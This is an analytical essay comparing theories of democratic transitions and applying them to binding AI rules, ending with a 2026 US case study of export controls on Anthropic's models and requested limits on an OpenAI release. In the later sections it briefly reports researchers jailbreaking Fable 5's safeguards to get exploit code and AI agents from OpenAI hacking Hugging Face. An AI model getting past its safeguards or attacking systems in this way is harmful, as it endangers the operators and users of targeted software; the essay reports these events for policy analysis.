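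Over 500 years, however, the countries that grew most did become more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues think that some societies took a path toward both wealth and democracy at a critical juncture such as European colonization, while others took a path toward neither. This is still a structural explanation, since nobody alive in 1960 could choose their country's colonial history. But it gives no reason to expect that two decades of economic growth will make a dictatorship democratize.

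The test can't rule out everything. Two standard errors on either side of the 0.010 estimate give a range of −0.060 to 0.080, which just includes the original 0.072, although some of the other methods Acemoglu and colleagues tried exclude it. Countries that already have the highest possible score cannot improve however rich they become, which can pull the estimate toward zero. And if wealth changes politics over several generations, a comparison of five-year intervals would miss the effect. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that this is logically possible but doubt it, because they found no relationship over a century.

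The democracy score also mixes onset with survival. A follow-up paper by the same economists, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, separated the two and found that income neither caused transitions to democracy nor prevented its breakdown. The result on breakdown contradicts the one finding on which Przeworski and Limongi agreed with Boix and Stokes. Nobody disputes that rich democracies survived, only whether wealth was the reason. The 736 years of survival came from only thirty-two democracies, many of them in western Europe, and whatever made those countries rich may also have made their politics stable.

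Experience outside Europe gives this doubt some support. *Level of Development and Democracy*, which covers Latin America from 1945 to 1996, found that development had only a modest effect. Some poor democracies lasted, while some in countries with moderately high incomes did not. Haggard and Kaufman's review adds Benin, Mongolia and Ghana, which were poor when they became democracies in the early 1990s and were still democracies many years later. But the review also reports that the link between income and democratic survival grew stronger after the Cold War. In Svolik's analysis, economic development made democracies more likely to become secure, and poor economic performance brought down insecure ones.

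### What counts as a transition

Researchers also disagree because they count different events. Haggard and Kaufman compared two leading datasets and found only 55.4% overlap. One dataset came from Cheibub and colleagues, who continued the classification that Przeworski used. They call a country a democracy if voters elect its executive and legislature, it has more than one party, and power has changed hands under the same electoral rules. The other, Polity, scores each country from −10 to 10 and also takes into account limits on the executive and how open political competition is. Researchers who use it often treat 6 as the threshold for democracy. Of Cheibub and colleagues' 65 transitions, 21 had Polity scores below 6. Haggard and Kaufman think those countries became, at best, regimes that held elections while restricting the opposition.

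The requirement that power change hands can also exclude countries that appear democratic. Botswana has held regular multiparty elections since independence in 1966, but the same party won all of them until 2024. Under a strict version of the rule, Botswana counts as a dictatorship for nearly sixty years.

Such choices matter a great deal because transitions are rare and reclassifying a few would change the results. Przeworski and Limongi count 49 transitions to democracy, only three of them in countries with incomes above $6,000. Geddes describes work by David Epstein and colleagues, who added a middle category of partial democracy. Development then predicted movement into and out of this category well, but predicted direct changes from full autocracy to full democracy less well. Geddes suggests that rising income may soften dictatorships more reliably than it ends them.

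She also suggests that careful studies keep contradicting each other because "democratization" may be one name for several processes. Models in which the rich fear being taxed by a poor majority fit nineteenth-century Europe and much of Latin America. But in many African and postcommunist dictatorships, the rulers became rich by ruling, and the main conflict was between them and everyone else. A study that averages across both kinds of country may therefore not describe either kind accurately.

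### How many transitions did anyone choose?

Reading the histories of individual transitions avoids some of these problems, because the researcher can look for the mechanism that a theory describes. Haggard and Kaufman (2012) did this in *Inequality and Regime Change* for transitions between 1980 and 2000. They found distributive conflict, meaning that pressure from poorer groups over wealth and income helped to force the change, in just over half of the cases. That share is low for theories that treat such conflict as the main cause of transitions. The test is also generous to Acemoglu and Robinson, since Haggard and Kaufman did not check whether rulers gave people the vote to make a promise of redistribution believable.

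In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) studied 270 episodes of democratization since 1800, using eight definitions of the term. He started with 316 episodes from the standard datasets and dropped 46 because he could find no democratic reform at the recorded time. For each remaining episode, he wrote a summary from histories, diaries, newspapers and memoirs. He then judged how well the episode fitted five theories in which rulers choose democracy, and whether the rulers had made a serious mistake that contributed to the outcome. The table gives averages across the eight definitions, and one episode can appear in several rows.

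| What Treisman looked for | Share of episodes where it probably applied |
|---|---|
| **Rulers chose democracy:** | |
| as a compromise after a long deadlock | 16% |
| to make a promise of redistribution believable | 5% |
| to win votes against a rival party | 5% |
| to persuade citizens to fight in a war | 5% |
| to reduce patronage | 2% |
| for at least one of these reasons | 29% |
| **Rulers made a mistake:** | |
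| alienating the army or security forces | 26% |
| using violence that strengthened the opposition | 22% |
| mishandling an election or referendum | 22% |
| refusing concessions that might have saved them | 13% |
| making concessions that got out of hand | 10% |
| at least one mistake of any kind | 74% |

In Chile, for example, General Augusto Pinochet held a referendum in 1988 on whether he should stay in power. His advisers had seen the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos disgraced by a fraudulent election two years earlier, so they made fraud impossible. Pinochet was certain he would win. When he lost, other members of the junta refused his demand for a state of emergency.

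Early in 1848 Adolphe Thiers urged King Louis-Philippe of France to add fifty or a hundred thousand voters to the electorate. The king refused because he did not want to lose his parliamentary majority, and he soon lost his throne. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a threatened elite extends the vote because it sees a revolution coming. Treisman found mass unrest before 75% to 84% of transitions, depending on the definition, so the threat was common. But rulers often misjudged it, and in many cases the people who overthrew them brought in democracy.

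These findings are a problem for both explanations. Wealth and class structure change too slowly to explain why a general misreads an opinion poll in a particular year. Bargaining theorists explain concessions by what each side expects to gain, but many of these rulers were badly wrong about what they would gain. Treisman counts even Spain as democratization by mistake, because Franco and his allies left power to people they trusted to preserve the regime, who dismantled it. He agrees that a pact followed, but he classifies any episode with a significant earlier mistake as a mistake.

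That rule and his definition both raise the total. He counts a choice as a mistake if it was worse for the ruler than another feasible one, even if the ruler had no way of knowing. With ten kinds of mistake to choose from, a historian could probably find one in most long dictatorships, including those that survived. Treisman studied only episodes that ended in democratization, and he makes no general causal claim. To show that mistakes cause transitions, someone would need to compare these rulers with dictators who alienated their generals and stayed in office.

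He tried to avoid reading too much into the histories. A second researcher coded fourteen of the episodes from the same sources and also classified twelve as mistakes. About two-thirds of the rulers who made one mistake made at least two, so rejecting a single judgment would often leave the classification unchanged. The share of episodes classified as mistakes stayed between 67% and 85% under all eight definitions, so it is much less sensitive to measurement than many statistical findings about income.

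Treisman's evidence weakens the theory of pacts less than the 74% suggests, because a mistake can lead rulers to negotiate, and bargaining can then settle what they keep. In about 19% of episodes, one of the five deliberate-choice theories applied after a mistake had already weakened the ruler. Pinochet, for example, negotiated protections for the army after his defeat.

### Why some pacts fail

Research on pacts used to concentrate on those that worked. *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule* (Iakovlev, 2022) also covers the failures. Iakovlev found forty-five occasions since 1974 when rulers in a political crisis opened talks with the opposition about the future of the regime and held at least one round. Twenty-nine led to democratization, which he measured by a rise in a widely used democracy index within three years. In nine cases, the talks collapsed or one side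 broke its essential promises. In the other seven, the sides kept their agreement, but it did not lead to democracy and sometimes produced only a new leader.

Trade unions made the clearest difference. They took part in over a third of the talks. None of those talks collapsed, and nearly all led to democratization. Without a union, talks usually succeeded only when the government was a party or military regime and the opposition had either well-established parties or the support of the Catholic Church. Spain's talks succeeded this way, with old opposition parties and no union taking part. Talks in Myanmar in 1988 and Egypt in 2013 produced no democracy, although Egypt had an established opposition party. Talks in Congo in 1992, under the personal dictatorship of Mobutu Sese Seko, failed even though the Church took part.

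Iakovlev's explanation is that strong organizations ease the commitment problem. A union can threaten an economically damaging strike, which is harder to repress than a demonstration. Its hierarchy can hold members to a deal, and it will still exist in a few years to respond if the government breaks its word. The pacts that included organized labor did best, which contradicts the older view that negotiators should keep mass movements out.

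Iakovlev's result also suggests that successful bargaining depends more on social structure than it first appears. If pacts work mainly where strong unions or parties already exist, whatever built those organizations explains much of the success. National wealth does not explain the pattern, because the countries where unions joined the negotiations were not significantly richer than the others. The class version of the structural explanation fits better, since Rueschemeyer and colleagues expected the organized strength of workers to matter more than income.

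Forty-five cases is a small sample, however, and a union's participation in talks may itself be a sign of a weak regime. All the unions that took part had organized major strikes before the breakdown, and a stronger dictator might have crushed them or taken them over. Iakovlev's explanation also does not cover almost a third of the democratizations. Because he measures outcomes only three years ahead, we can learn little from his results about whether democracies last. Tunisia's talks, in which the main union federation was central, count as a success, but in 2021 the country's president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.

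### Breakdown and replacement

Much of this evidence fits together better if onset has two stages. First a dictatorship breaks down, and then either a democracy or another dictatorship replaces it. Przeworski and Limongi count successive dictatorships as one regime, so their rates combine the two stages. The mistakes Treisman describes belong mostly to the first stage. He writes that a mistake at first causes only the regime's failure, and that democracy follows if other conditions permit. The unions, parties and churches that Iakovlev discusses matter more in the second stage. On this reading, social conditions would be poor at predicting the year a dictator falls and better at predicting what comes next.

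Social conditions help predict both when transitions begin and whether they last, so they cannot be confined to explaining survival while bargaining explains onset. Before 1925, income predicted the onset of democracy strongly and its survival only weakly. After 1945, income was of little use in predicting when a dictatorship would fall but helped considerably in predicting whether a democracy would last. Even then, richer democracies may have been stable for older reasons, not because of their income. The weak link between income and onset in this period does not show that bargaining explains onset either, since Treisman found a compromise between deadlocked sides in only about one transition in six.

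These studies hardly measure the terms of a transition, where the bargaining explanation is strongest. Sweden's proportional representation, for example, would not change the country's score on most of these scales. Case histories are needed to determine whether bargaining shaped those terms and whether the terms mattered later.

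## Applying the two explanations to binding AI rules

Political scientists do not appear to have applied the dispute over democratic transitions to AI regulation, so any application is an inference from the literature on democracy. The nearest published work comes from other fields. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviews what theories of international relations based on power, interests and ideas could contribute. It notes that AI has a few well-funded producers and many scattered users, which could affect how states bargain over rules. Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025) describes a contest in which governments use regulation to promote national interests and companies try to protect their own. In its simplest model, a government first decides whether to regulate conduct it considers harmful, and companies then decide whether to adapt their products or respond in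 some other way.

Here, a new binding rule is the counterpart of a new regime. The rule's onset is its adoption, and its terms are what it requires and who must comply. It survives if officials still enforce it years later and no other law has overridden it.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

The table lists five conditions that a structural explanation of AI rules could use. The direction of their effect is often unclear.

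| Condition | Possible measure | Why its effect is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers and concentrated computing power | Each firm's share of the computing power available for frontier models | A few firms are easier to supervise, but each has more money for resisting |
| State capacity to test models | Government testers' staff, computing power and access before release | Officials who can test may feel able to regulate, or may feel that testing is enough |
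| Public opinion | Surveys that repeat the same question | Many people may agree without caring enough to change their vote |
| Record of incidents | Number of incidents, weighted by the harm they did | Incidents may lead to new rules or only to better security |
| Rivalry between states | Gap between the best American and Chinese models on the same tests | Governments may fear falling behind, or may share a fear of accidents |

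Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. Five firms with 20% each would score 2,000, while three with 50%, 30% and 20% would score 3,800. But a score for developers would understate concentration if they all depended on the same suppliers. Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that power over AI also lies in control of finance, cloud platforms and supply chains. His framework is conceptual, and he leaves measurement to later research.

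The rules themselves can distort some of these measures. The laws of California, New York and Illinois require incident reporting, so recorded incidents will probably rise once they take effect, even if AI becomes no more dangerous. A government may also hire model testers only after it has decided to regulate. A fair test would therefore use figures from before a government adopts a rule.

Rivalry is hard to separate from what politicians say about it. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, as saying in September that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its edge over China. He may have been describing a real constraint, but someone who opposed regulation for other reasons could make the same argument. Researchers therefore need a measure of rivalry that does not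 rely on politicians' statements.

### Public opinion in 2026

Opinion is the easiest of the five to track. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, and 52% again in June 2026. No American law on frontier models took effect before 2026, so a change in this kind of concern does not explain the timing well. A structuralist could answer that laws take years to write, or that people came to feel more strongly without changing their answer.

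Surveys about regulation itself found large majorities in favor, though the size depended on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in February and March, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it had done too much. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll from the same week, 91% considered it very or somewhat important to set guardrails for AI, and 81% put safety ahead of innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

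These figures are less informative about licensing or a moratorium. The closest figure for licensing is in 630 KHOW's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026), a radio station's report of a poll in which 68% supported a formal review process for advanced models. Nearly eight in ten people in the Quinnipiac poll favored slowing or stopping AI development, but that figure combines two different policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the results do not show which goal respondents would give up first.

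Voters did not clearly trust either party to carry out their wishes on AI. In the poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Party loyalties may also change opinion. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff study how AI policymaking in the United States became partisan after at first appearing bipartisan. If politicians' choices can divide the public like this, opinion is partly a product of bargaining.

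A comparison across countries gives a better test. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Average support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries and among the highest in the United States. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals. Across the whole sample, they chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. In China the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

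Although public opinion was similar across the seven countries, their governments had taken very different approaches, and Lundgren and Tallberg judged the American one the least consistent with what citizens wanted. This weakens the case that opinion is the decisive condition, but the countries also differ in wealth, political system and the size of their AI industries, and a structuralist could point to any of these instead.

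### Who can bargain, and with what

Each of the main actors has something that the others want.

| Actor | What it can offer | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Early access to models, safety information, acceptance of outside audits | Technical cooperation, or the product itself in a strict market |
| National governments | One rule for the whole country, public contracts, legal certainty | Permission to sell or export |
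| American states and their allies in Congress | Laws that match those of other states | Votes for preemption |
| Campaigners and unions | Public support for a compromise | Endorsements, and peace at the next election |
| Rival governments | Matching restraint and access for inspectors | Both of these |

In the United States, the most obvious side payment, a benefit one side gives to win consent to something else, is federal preemption of state laws. Kat Cammack, a Republican member of the House, said companies could not really survive under rules from fifty states, according to NPR. Firms might therefore accept a stricter federal law if it replaced the state ones. But many Democrats, and Republicans who want to protect states' powers, oppose broad limits on state regulation.

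The actors are also divided, much as O'Donnell and Schmitter would expect. OpenAI and Anthropic often disagree about which rules are necessary, although leaders of both have supported independent checks on how they develop models. Among Republicans, Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves, while Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, called for restrictions. In September, Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber of Congress from January, and so had little reason to settle before their bargaining position improved.

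In a version of Przeworski's game adapted to this situation, firms willing to accept outside checks would be the Reformers, and those that reject all binding rules the Hardliners. Legislators who would trade preemption for safety requirements would be the Moderates, and those who want to ban advanced AI the Radicals. The game then implies that a firm will support a binding rule if it expects to do well under the rule and trusts the Moderates not to side with the Radicals later. A researcher could check the first condition in advance, for example by finding out whether the firm already does the testing a bill would require.

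Firms can influence a government's preferences as well as bargain with it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. A captured legislature might agree with the firms before negotiations begin. The result would look like a consensual bargain, but the firms' earlier influence would explain it.

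### Predictions that differ

If conditions determine the outcome, places with similar conditions should adopt similar rules at similar times, whoever negotiates them. If bargaining determines it, outcomes should vary with splits, concessions and side payments even when conditions stay the same. If the stronger side imposes the rules, as it usually did in McFaul's postcommunist cases, AI rules would be adopted without the consent of the firms they cover.

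| Evidence | Conditions decisive | Bargaining decisive | Imposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places with similar conditions | Similar rules at similar times | Different rules where negotiators or their offers differ | Rules wherever a government is able and willing to act alone |
| The months before adoption | A measured condition changes | A split opens or someone makes a new offer | The government goes ahead despite firms' objections |
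| The final text | Much the same whoever drafts it | Terms that someone demanded in return for consent | Few of the terms that firms asked for |

The fact that a government imposed a rule does not show why it did so. It may have acted because conditions had recently made it strong enough, or because an official chose to use a power that had existed for years. Consent is also hard to observe, because a firm may endorse a bill out of fear of a harsher one, or publicly attack a bill that would do it little harm. Researchers can make some progress by comparing successive drafts with the firms' earlier letters and testimony, and by dating each concession.

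American states are useful to compare because they deal with the same firms under the same federal government. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 AI bills that state legislators introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. They looked for combinations of conditions associated with many or few bills. Two combinations were associated with many bills: a younger population with Democratic-leaning voters, and high income with a Democratic governor. Six states had both: California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington.

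California, New York and Illinois are also the states with well-known frontier laws, as a structuralist would expect. But the other three states had the same combinations of conditions, so these do not explain why California, New York and Illinois took the lead. Denford and colleagues counted AI bills of all kinds, most of which have little to do with frontier models, and a bill is much easier to introduce than to pass. They also measured a state's capacity by its income, but a rich state may employ nobody who can test a model.

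They conclude that money enables a state to govern AI and that political will determines whether it does. In *Making AI policy*, Grossmann interviewed Chinnu Parinandi, whose research also found that both party and institutional capacity shape state laws. Party affiliation could support either the structural or the bargaining explanation. A state's partisan lean changes slowly and nobody controls it, but a governor is an identifiable person who can sign or veto a bill.

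### Where a sudden incident belongs

Structuralists and bargaining theorists can both cite a serious AI incident as evidence. Its likelihood depends on how capable and widespread models are, so structuralists can call it a structural condition. But an incident also strengthens the people who want regulation and weakens those who don't, so bargaining theorists can say it works by changing the negotiations. The dispute is easier to test if the frequency of incidents counts as a structural condition and the response to a particular incident counts as evidence.

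In July 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Claims Journal reports. Governments around the world could respond to this event. The structural explanation would be better if governments in similar conditions responded alike, and the bargaining explanation would be better if their responses depended on who was negotiating with whom. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI is an American company, so the US government has more ways to pressure it than other governments do.

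Acemoglu and Robinson's model also suggests that campaigners will insist on a law if they doubt that firms' voluntary promises will outlast public alarm. That alarm may fade after an incident, as the threat of revolt does in the model. In late September, Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to outside safety assessments and tighter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. If the model applies, we would expect campaigners to have rejected this deal even if they approved of every measure in it.

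The political scientist John Kingdon proposed a rival account in which timing depends largely on coincidence. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, describes its three partly independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a dramatic event or a new statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions and drop those that seem unworkable or unacceptable. The political stream consists of the public mood, interest groups and the makeup of the government. A policy window is a short period in which a proposal can advance because the three streams come together, usually with the help of someone who has promoted it for years.

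On Kingdon's account, the rule that follows an incident should closely resemble a proposal that existed before it. A bargaining theorist would expect the proposal to change as each side won concessions. Kingdon's account also explains how a problem can get attention without leading to a law. Schiff analyzed 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that broad statements about ethics often led to no specific solution. He suggests that the available solutions may have been technically difficult or politically unacceptable.

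A window for regulation can also open too early. Tech Policy Press' *The end of the beginning for AI policy* argues that the 2022 window opened before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared, so legislators tried to regulate technology that did not yet exist. Bracy, in *AI risks are here*, describes governments turning toward concrete risks, especially in cybersecurity, while still asking whether some shock would bring more regulation. That gradual shift fits a structural explanation better than one that depends on a single event.

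Like the bargaining school, Kingdon's account can become circular. In mid-September 2026, warnings from industry leaders gave some members of Congress a new sense of urgency, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already published a comprehensive proposal. But most members were about to leave Washington until after the election, and party leaders disagreed about whether Congress should act. One could say that the political stream was missing and the window never opened, but that explanation would fit any failure. A useful test would have to identify open windows before anyone knows whether a law will pass.

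### Limits of the analogy

A government can legislate over firms without their consent, whereas the opposition to a dictator usually has no such power. Governments therefore normally regulate an industry by imposing rules, but they may negotiate if they lack the expertise to write a rule or check compliance, or if they fear that firms will move elsewhere. Lancieri argues that governments have to weigh the risk of firms leaving against the drawbacks of fragmented rules. Agreements between countries are closer to the pacts described in the democracy literature, because no higher authority can impose terms on the United States or China. The analogy may therefore fit a moratorium between rival states better than a national law.

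Unlike a ruler leaving office, an AI company that accepts a safety law keeps its property and its managers. Guarantees should therefore matter less to it than they did to Spain's old officials or Sweden's Conservatives, and compromise should be easier. This holds for reporting requirements but much less for a ban on the company's main product. The stakes also look different to people who think AI could threaten human survival. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about that possibility.

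The cases are few and not independent. Legislators copy one another, so similar laws in several states are weaker evidence for the structural explanation than laws adopted independently would be. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) found the same difficulty with governments' public lists of their own AI systems. Similar lists may result from copying, similar administrative problems or widely shared norms. A large market's rules can also spread without imitation by legislators. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt the strictest standard worldwide to avoid making several versions of a product. Democratic transitions also came in waves, but researchers had hundreds to compare.

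The other large difference is how fast conditions change. Incomes and class structures change over decades, but AI capabilities can change within months, faster than most legislatures can pass a bill. Conditions might therefore explain the timing of AI rules better than they explain the year a dictatorship falls. But researchers would have to measure them almost continuously, and Lundgren and Tallberg expect public preferences to keep shifting as people experience AI's effects. A rule's survival is also harder to judge, because the rule may stay in force for years after the models it was written for have disappeared.

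## Can licensing arrive without a bargain? The United States in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Congress had never passed a law requiring a license for an AI model. Ten days before the Commerce Department's order, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

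### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit flaws in software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company considered it too risky to distribute widely and shared it with a limited group of companies and institutions. By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple and Microsoft.

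Officials drafted an executive order in response. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of AI executives but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had just spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former AI czar. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Semafor reported that OpenAI had supported the order.

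He signed a revised version on June 2 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. Under Section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

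The table lists the main events and whether the law left each firm free to refuse.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the firm legally refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits access to Mythos | It was Anthropic's own decision |
| June 2 | Trump signs the order on voluntary testing | Yes |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again | No, the license requirement still covered everyone else |
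| June 26 | OpenAI gives only selected partners access to GPT-5.6, at the government's request | Yes |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls, and both models return the next day | No requirement remained |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | Yes |
| August 4 | Officials show firms the finished framework | Yes |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government issued its order after learning of the researchers' report.

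Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, then examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions.

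On July 7 a source told Axios that OpenAI had received a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed the phrase in the same article, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model two days later.

The White House has not publicly released the framework that the June order called for. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that reviewed it with officials on August 4. An August Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models, which developers do not publish for others to run, and did not clearly define which of these were advanced or dangerous enough to qualify. Officials did not let the companies copy or photograph the text, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026). One source in that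 report said the government was in effect relying on firms to know when they were making a new frontier model.

### How an export control worked as a license

American export law covers information as well as goods. If the Commerce Department thinks a particular export is dangerous, it can send the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Commerce used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

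The letter to Anthropic used both powers. It required a license before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the two models. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it could comply only by switching the models off. Americans needed no license, but they could not use Fable 5 again until Commerce reversed its decision.

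This rule was binding because it carried criminal penalties, whereas OpenAI received only a request. The term "de facto licensing" therefore fits OpenAI's case better than that of Anthropic, which faced an actual license requirement of doubtful legality.

The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user of Fable 5 receives answers but never obtains the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access. The House passed it in January, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power.

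Commerce could reply that using a model gradually gives away the technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests more narrowly that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is harder to see how it justifies blocking a request to summarize a contract.

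Commerce also cited a regulation on military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying it to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

The disclaimer in the June order may also have had little legal significance. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing regime by executive order without some statute behind it, in which case he was disclaiming a power he did not have. Export law gave Commerce at least an arguable statutory basis, though Congress had written that law for other purposes.

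### Did a new capability force the government's hand?

A structural explanation of these events would start with what the models could do. By the spring, a private company had a tool that could help break into important computer systems, and the government responsible for defending those systems could hardly ignore it. Fortune (2026) reported that an administration that had opposed AI regulation began preparing an order after Mythos appeared.

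Even if Anthropic had never built Mythos, officials would probably have faced a model with similar capability within about three months. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.6 was competitive with the April version of Mythos on one test of hacking ability, while producing only about a third as much text. A source told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was what happened with models of that caliber.

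Capability explains the timing fairly well, but not the order's terms. Mythos was just as capable on May 21, when Trump refused to sign the order, as on June 2, when he signed it. In between, the maximum period for government access fell from 90 days to 30. Just Security cites press reports that this cut did much to overcome the industry's objections.

It also does not easily explain why Commerce acted against Fable 5. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could identify them too. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, as Spencer Fane notes. Officials may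 have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else someone could do with Fable 5 once its safeguards had failed. That is a reasonable worry, but their letter to Anthropic gave no specific details, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

On September 3, OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 below that level. If capability alone led to restrictions, the government should have held Astra back for longer than GPT-5.6, but it did not stop the release.

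A structuralist can answer that the danger depends on the gap between a model's abilities and the defenses against it. By September, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and officials had had the summer to prepare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said in June that the model had to stay locked down until the government had secured its own systems, perhaps within weeks. This explanation fits the sequence of events better, but it is also harder to disprove because outsiders can't measure how prepared the government was.

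### Force, and the quarrel with Anthropic

The June 12 letter was an imposition, because the stronger side set a rule that took effect immediately and without the firm's consent. Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. He described the export control as a last resort. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding over a narrow jailbreak, for which the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

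The government also had a long-running dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to how the armed forces could use its models. After contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. When the export control came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein reported at the time that the government had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

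But the quarrel doesn't explain everything. The jailbreak report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little reason to want Anthropic's product banned. Within two weeks, officials had also restricted OpenAI, which was not in a comparable dispute. According to a report that Gizmodo cites, officials had been considering using export law to control AI models for months, so they may not have invented the method to punish one company. Commerce also withdrew the controls after eighteen days, although a longer ban would have done Anthropic more damage.

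The clearest difference between the two firms is that Anthropic received an order and OpenAI received a request. This may reflect hostility toward Anthropic, or it may reflect the firms' different situations. OpenAI had not yet released its model and agreed to wait, whereas Anthropic had already released its own and, if Sacks is right, refused to withdraw it. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused to wait.

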